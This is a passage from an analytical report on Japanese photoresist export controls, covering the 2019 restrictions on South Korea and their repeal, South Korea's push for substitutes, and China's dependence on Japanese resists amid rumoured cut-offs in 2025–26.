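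Even at the upper bound, the interruption could have been hard to see. According to METI's timeline of the dispute, the ministry issued its first individual licence on 8 August, 35 days after the controls took effect. That licence must have been for resist, since approvals for the other two materials came later. If no controlled resist had shipped during those 35 days and shipments had been normal for the rest of the 92-day quarter, the quarter's total would have fallen by about 10%. The raw data also show a spike in resist imports in July, probably from last-minute buying, which would have offset some of the loss.

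The study therefore rules out a collapse in the overall resist trade, but not a short stoppage in EUV resist. The Belgian figures suggest that Samsung took that risk seriously.

### Easing and repeal

Japan eased its restrictions on photoresists first. On 20 December 2019, METI again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist transactions, less than six months after withdrawing them. The decision came a few days before Prime Minister Shinzo Abe met President Moon Jae-in (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide stayed under individual licences for more than three years.

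Those restrictions ended after relations improved. In early March 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government in South Korea proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the wartime labourers in place of the Japanese companies. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced on 16 March that Japan would restore bulk licences. It said South Korea had strengthened its export-control authority and would withdraw its WTO complaint. The change took effect on 23 March, according to METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023), and South Korea returned to the white list on 21 July.

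METI again gave export control as its reason, and South Korea's system may well have improved. But the partial easing and the repeal both coincided with meetings between the two countries' leaders, so politics probably played a part.

### South Korea's search for substitutes

The South Korean government treated the controls as a warning about its dependence on Japanese materials in general. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support their production at home. In July 2020 it expanded the list to 338.

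The clearest success was in hydrogen fluoride. The South Korean company Soulbrain had a process for mass-producing it at high purity by January 2020, and in September Samsung said it had begun using domestic hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Makioka and Zhang collected financial accounts from four South Korean chemical companies, including Soulbrain. The companies' average sales were 39% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and their investment roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. Demand for chips was also growing, so the controls cannot account for all of these increases.

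Japanese suppliers also expanded in South Korea, partly to avoid losing their customers. Four of them increased their Korean sales by 56% over the same periods and doubled their capital investment there in 2019. Their parent companies' sales in Japan fell three years in a row, by about 15% in total. None of the five leading resist makers was in this sample, but Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR have since invested in South Korean plants too.

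These plants make South Korea less vulnerable to Japanese export licensing decisions, as long as they have enough of any ingredients that come from Japan. However, South Korea still depends on Japanese companies.

South Korean companies have a harder task in resists than they had in hydrogen fluoride. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) compared listed South Korean firms before and after the dispute. Firms able to make the controlled materials added production capacity and sold more, but they did not increase their research spending. The study found no evidence that the subsidies raised research spending either, although firms' profits improved. More capacity helps a company that already knows how to purify a chemical much more than one that still has to develop an EUV resist and get it through a chipmaker's tests.

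Some early reports were too optimistic about South Korea's progress. The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* linked the country's 2019 trade deficit with Japan, the smallest in 16 years, to growing self-sufficiency. But the controls were in force for only half of that year, and a slump in memory chips would have cut purchases from Japan anyway.

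South Korea still relies on Japanese materials. In January 2026, its government began a new effort to reduce that dependence because China had banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses (The Korea Times, 2026). Japanese suppliers might be unable to deliver even if their own government did not restrict exports. The shortage of resist solvents later that year posed the same risk to Samsung and SK hynix.

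### Failed leverage or unused leverage?

Makioka and Zhang conclude that export controls by a single country have limited power, because companies find other suppliers and move production. The case of hydrogen fluoride supports this conclusion. Japanese shipments almost stopped, yet in October 2019 South Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production. The source for this statement is CISTEC, which strongly defends Japan's position, but it is still good evidence because South Korea was pursuing a WTO complaint at the time and had a strong reason to point to any damage. However, the government might also have wanted to reassure investors, so it could have left out small disruptions.

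If Japan wanted to make Seoul reverse the court rulings, it did not succeed while Moon was in office. Yoon's compensation plan gave Japan much of what it wanted, but it came nearly four years after the restrictions began, from a new president who wanted closer ties with Japan. By then Japan had been allowing resist exports under bulk licences again for more than three years, so pressure on resist supplies can hardly explain the plan.

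Japan barely used its leverage over resists. It did not restrict ArF or KrF resists, approved exports of EUV resist within weeks, and restored bulk licences before the end of the year. South Korea coped with these restrictions, but that is very little evidence of how it would cope if Japan refused to supply resists.

Hydrogen fluoride is a poor guide to how hard photoresist would have been to replace. Before the dispute, South Korea bought 63% of its imported hydrogen fluoride from China and 32% from Japan, by value. The Japanese material was often purer, so chipmakers could not simply switch to the Chinese material, but South Korean companies knew how to handle the chemical and had a clear purity target. South Korea depended on Japan for 88% of its photoresist imports, and each replacement resist would have needed its own development and qualification.

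The threat of restrictions also gave Japan's largest resist customers a reason to look for other sources, even though Japan withheld almost none of the resist they needed. An index of uncertainty about South Korean trade policy reached its highest level in two decades in July and August 2019, before anyone could know how METI would handle the applications. Samsung's purchases from Belgium rose in the same quarter.

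## China's dependence on Japanese photoresists and its efforts to replace them

China buys more than a quarter of the world's chip photoresist and makes very little of the advanced kinds. Its relations with Japan have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Rumours that Japan had stopped selling photoresist to China spread within weeks and again in mid-2026, but Chinese trade figures and Japan's published export rules give them little support.

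### CSET's argument

Khan and colleagues rated China's ability to make each input to chip production, and classed photoresists as a chokepoint because China had little ability to make them. In 2019 Chinese companies had less than 5% of world photoresist sales. Ruihong sold i-line resist for chips at the 350 nm node and older, and Kempur (also known as Beijing Kehua) had a KrF resist for the 150 nm node and older. Nata and others were still developing ArF resists, and no Chinese company had an EUV resist. Khan and colleagues attributed China's weakness in photoresists to a lack of experience and production technology and to limited access to raw materials.

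Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported chips so that they could withhold those chips from military and surveillance projects. The main recommendation was to deny China chipmaking equipment, above all EUV and ArF immersion scanners, with controls on materials in addition. In the summary, Khan urged allies to control both photomasks and photoresists, but in the detailed options Khan recommended photomask controls more firmly, writing only that the United States, Japan and South Korea "can" adopt wider controls on resists.

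Withholding resist would work faster than withholding machines. A scanner already in China can run for years, but a factory uses up resist continually, which Khan compared to a printer using up ink. It would also be less selective, because ArF immersion resist is used to make ordinary 28 nm chips as well as advanced 7 nm ones. Khan wanted all the producing countries to act together and restrict only items that China could not make itself. Allied companies' factories in China could be exempt.

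CSET's later export-control advice focused on equipment. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* recommended controls on advanced machines and their components, and *Preserving the Chokepoints* called for a new multilateral arrangement to control machines. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory also publishes the *Supply Chain Explorer*, which switched most of its market shares from 2019 to 2024 data in July 2025. The tool assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, so its market shares don't measure how much photoresist Japan exports.

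CSET also studied a 2018 series in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily on 35 technologies that China had to import. The list includes photoresists, but the entry is poor evidence about chips because its headline is about semiconductors while its text is about resists for LCD screens, according to CSET's translation, *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). The series is more useful on why Chinese companies kept importing. Many doubted the quality of domestic products, and university breakthroughs often never reached the market.

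### What Chinese companies now sell

China has since made real progress in KrF resists and a start in ArF.

| Resist | Chinese suppliers in 2019 | Chinese suppliers in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| i-line | Ruihong, for 350 nm and older | established domestic production |
| KrF | Kempur, for 150 nm and older | Kempur, Xuzhou B&C and Ruihong's parent Jingrui in volume; Shanghai Sinyang on a small scale |
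| ArF, dry and immersion | in development | Nata and Xuzhou B&C |
| EUV | none | research only |

Much of the recent detail comes from Shi (2026), *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* ("Japan does not dare cut off photoresist"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Kempur, one of the main domestic suppliers of KrF resist, has begun trial production in Shanghai on a new line with a capacity of about 1,000 tonnes. Leading customers have approved more than 30 resists from Xuzhou B&C for processes from 90 nm down to 28 nm. The company's ArF resists have reached the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory.

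Nata had six ArF resists approved and on sale by the end of 2025, and Shi describes it as the only Chinese company selling an ArF immersion resist for 28 nm in commercial batches. But its resist sales that year were a little over 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, equal to less than half a percent of China's whole chip-resist market, which Shi puts at $771 million in 2024. China can therefore have several approved domestic resists and still depend almost entirely on imports.

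Shanghai Sinyang has worked on resists since about 2016. It still earns most of its money from plating and cleaning chemicals and sells only some KrF resist, according to *フォトレジストに露光装置* (Sugimoto, 2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. The company received 11 million yuan in government subsidies for resist development in 2025.

Resists made in China can still depend on Japanese raw materials. Mitsubishi Chemical, for example, sells resist makers a material called Lithomax. Kempur has begun making some of its own resins, including the polyhydroxystyrene used in KrF resists, according to yam News' *大陸不是南韓* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary that relies partly on Chinese social media.

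China is still at the research stage in EUV resists. It issued its first testing standard for them in October 2025, but without access to EUV machines, its resist makers can't run the repeated trials that a chipmaker needs, and they have no domestic customers.

### Paying chipmakers to switch

China's main state semiconductor investment fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. TrendForce relayed a report that Beijing was directing the second phase towards resists and other key materials, though most of the money raised across the three phases was meant for other purposes.

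The government also encourages chipmakers to buy domestic resist. According to yam News, Shanghai and other places pay them a subsidy of at least 10% when they do, and officials consider a factory's use of Chinese materials when they approve projects. The second measure is probably stronger, because a 10% discount hardly compensates for the risk of ruined wafers, while a company that needs approval for a new factory has a good reason to test local suppliers' products.

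### Why the self-sufficiency rates conflict

Published estimates of how much of its own resist China makes differ by a factor of three or more for the same product.

| What the rate covers | Rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chip resists | about 10% | 2024 | Anue, relayed by TrendForce |
| All chip resists | about 15% | 2024 | Shi |
| g-line and i-line | over 30% | mid-2026 | Shi |
| g-line and i-line, 6- and 8-inch wafers and simpler 12-inch ones | over 60% | mid-2026 | yam News |
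| KrF | about 5% | reported in late 2025 | Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce |
| KrF | over 15% | 2025 | Shi |
| KrF | under 5% | mid-2026 | yam News |
| ArF | almost none | reported in late 2025 | Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce |

The g-line, used for the simplest chips, has an even longer wavelength than the i-line. Part of the disagreement over older resists comes from the choice of wafers. The KrF figures are harder to reconcile because none of the sources explains whether its figure measures value or volume, or whether it includes foreign-owned factories in China. Shi and yam News both argue that China could withstand an embargo, so they have a reason to prefer high numbers. The low KrF figure in yam News is therefore more notable, though it may be out of date.

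These rates also can't be compared directly with CSET's figure of under 5%, which is a share of world sales. China accounted for 28.2% of world demand in 2024, according to Shi. If Chinese companies met 15% of that demand and exported nothing, they would have about 4% of the world market (0.15 × 28.2%). China's share of world sales could therefore still be below 5%, even though its companies sell much better products than in 2019.

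Asia Times reported a goal of 40% self-sufficiency for 2026, but attributed it to a pseudonymous columnist. The goal looks out of reach, since self-sufficiency was 10–15% in 2024 and chipmakers take a long time to approve a resist.

### Why ArF immersion resist matters most

Losing EUV resist would do little immediate harm to China. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV scanners there since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have almost no use for the resist.

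Chinese chipmakers depend on ArF immersion lithography instead of EUV. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* notes that SMIC reportedly used it to make the 7 nm chips in Huawei's 5G phones. To print such fine patterns without EUV, a chipmaker splits one layer into several patterning steps, which often means coating the wafer with resist more than once. Working around the EUV restrictions this way therefore increases China's need for ArF resist, which it also needs for 28 nm production.

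### The rumoured cut-offs

The first rumour, which spread on Chinese social media around 18 and 19 November 2025, claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping resist. None of them sells it. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical supplies resist ingredients. Asia Times reported that stock speculators appeared to be behind the story. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in Nata rose 11.1% and those in Kempur's parent, Red Avenue, rose 14.1%.

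Some news outlets then reported a halt as fact, including the Asia Business Daily in *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments*, published on 1 December. Commercial Times reported, more plausibly, that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese factories. Its industry sources also offered an innocent explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had rationed smaller customers. A chipmaker can find such rationing hard to distinguish from an unannounced embargo. Shin-Etsu reportedly cited production limits in 2021 too, when it halted deliveries to China.

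Shi reports second-hand that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied at a press conference on 3 December 2025 that Japan had stopped exporting photoresist to China, though his denial does not rule out slower deliveries.

According to a bigger story that appeared in late June 2026, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had refused all new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist, cut back on KrF and withdrawn their engineers. Shi found no trace of this on the companies' websites or in the Japanese trade press. That lack of coverage would be surprising if four competitors had abandoned one of their largest markets at once.

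### What Chinese customs data can show

One version of the 2026 rumour included numbers. It claimed that China had imported only 111.3 tonnes of chip-grade resist from Japan in the first quarter, 95% less than a year earlier, and none at all in February. Shi checked the customs records and found these totals for resist from Japan:

| Month of 2026 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| January | 1,622 |
| February | 1,495 |
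| March | 1,958 |
| April | 1,910 |
| May | 1,939 |

A 95% fall to 111 tonnes would have cut imports by about 2,100 tonnes in one quarter. Customs recorded a total of 5,075 tonnes for that quarter, so a drop that large should have been noticeable, but Shi found none. yam News gives a much higher total of 21,100 tonnes for January to May and reports a slight rise on the year before. Imports at the rate in Shi's table would total about 21,400 tonnes over twelve months, so yam News may have mistaken a full year's imports for five months'.

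A squeeze on ArF resist alone might not show up in the data, which do not list it separately. Most of the tonnage is probably cheap material for displays, circuit boards and other less demanding uses. South Korea paid an average of $150 a kilogram for Japanese resist in 2018. At that price, 21,400 tonnes would cost $3.2 billion a year, about four times China's entire chip-resist market.

If ArF resist made up 2% of imports by weight, that would be about 36 tonnes a month. Total imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March alone, so ArF shipments could stop completely without a noticeable change in the total. yam News claims that new ArF orders have fallen almost to zero, but its source is a social-media account, and the customs totals cannot confirm the claim because they do not list ArF separately. Order books or factory output would be better evidence.

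### Japan's export rules

yam News also claims that Japan added ArF and EUV resists to its export-control list in November 2025. METI's summary of that month's amendment does not support this. The amendment added three types of goods: machines for making peptides, certain metal powders, and modules containing reprogrammable chips. METI also adjusted the specifications of some existing entries. The new controls on the three goods took effect on 14 February 2026.

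Other recent changes to Japan's export controls concerned different parts of the chip industry. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under control in July 2023, and METI added more emerging technologies in May 2025. Shi reviewed the changes between 2023 and 2025 and found no ban on resists. EUV resists, which China can hardly use, were already on the control list in 2019 and needed a licence, but the list does not cover the ArF and KrF resists that China needs.

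METI can still block individual sales of unlisted goods. Japan's supplementary controls let it require a licence when it is worried about the buyer or a product's military use. Revisions to these controls took effect in October 2025, with METI citing renewed concern about states as military threats and the growing importance of dual-use technology. METI could use the controls to block ArF resist for a particular Chinese factory without publicly changing the list. The reports of a cut-off include no documents showing that it has done so.

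### What restrains each side

An embargo would cut Japanese companies off from a large market. If Chinese companies supplied 15% of the $771 million that China spent on photoresists in 2024, foreign suppliers sold the other roughly $650 million, most of them presumably Japanese. Demand had grown by 42% in a year. Chinese chipmakers would still lose far more in output than resist makers would lose in revenue, because world chip sales are more than a hundred times resist sales. Shi's argument that an embargo would hurt Japan more than China is therefore hard to believe. The more lasting harm to Japan would be Chinese chipmakers approving other resists and not returning to Japanese suppliers.

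South Korea could fill part of the gap. Its companies, led by Dongjin Semichem, already supply ArF resist to Samsung, and Shi argues that China could simply order from them. Chinese factories would still have to qualify each product, and Korean suppliers would need spare capacity. The United States might also press South Korea to block the sales, since Khan thought export controls on resists would require the cooperation of three countries, including South Korea.

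China has its own means of retaliation, and has used several of them in the dispute over Taiwan:

- In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, which DW (2026) noted can include rare earths. Within days there were reports of delayed rare-earth shipments, as The Star's *Japan calls for 'smooth' trade after reports of China snags* (2026) recorded.
- In February it put 20 Japanese companies and institutions, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, on its export-control list, according to the Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Export Controls on Japanese Firms*. In June Japan demanded that China withdraw a decision to list Japanese entities.
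- China also restricts exports of tungsten, and chipmakers use tungsten compounds widely, as Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, explained.

A cutoff of rare earths is the most serious of these threats, because China controls roughly 90% of world supply. But China has already restricted trade with Japan even though Japan has not embargoed resists, so Japan is already suffering part of the harm that was supposed to deter an embargo. Embargoes also push buyers to find alternatives. After China briefly halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Shin-Etsu built a recycling plant in Vietnam.

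On 8 September 2026 China imposed customs deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on wafers, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). The deposits, which apply to Shin-Etsu among others, are provisional until China finishes an anti-dumping investigation. Japan leads in the purest grades, but the world market for dichlorosilane is highly competitive, so Chinese buyers have other suppliers to try. A similar charge on ArF resist would fall mainly on China's own chipmakers.
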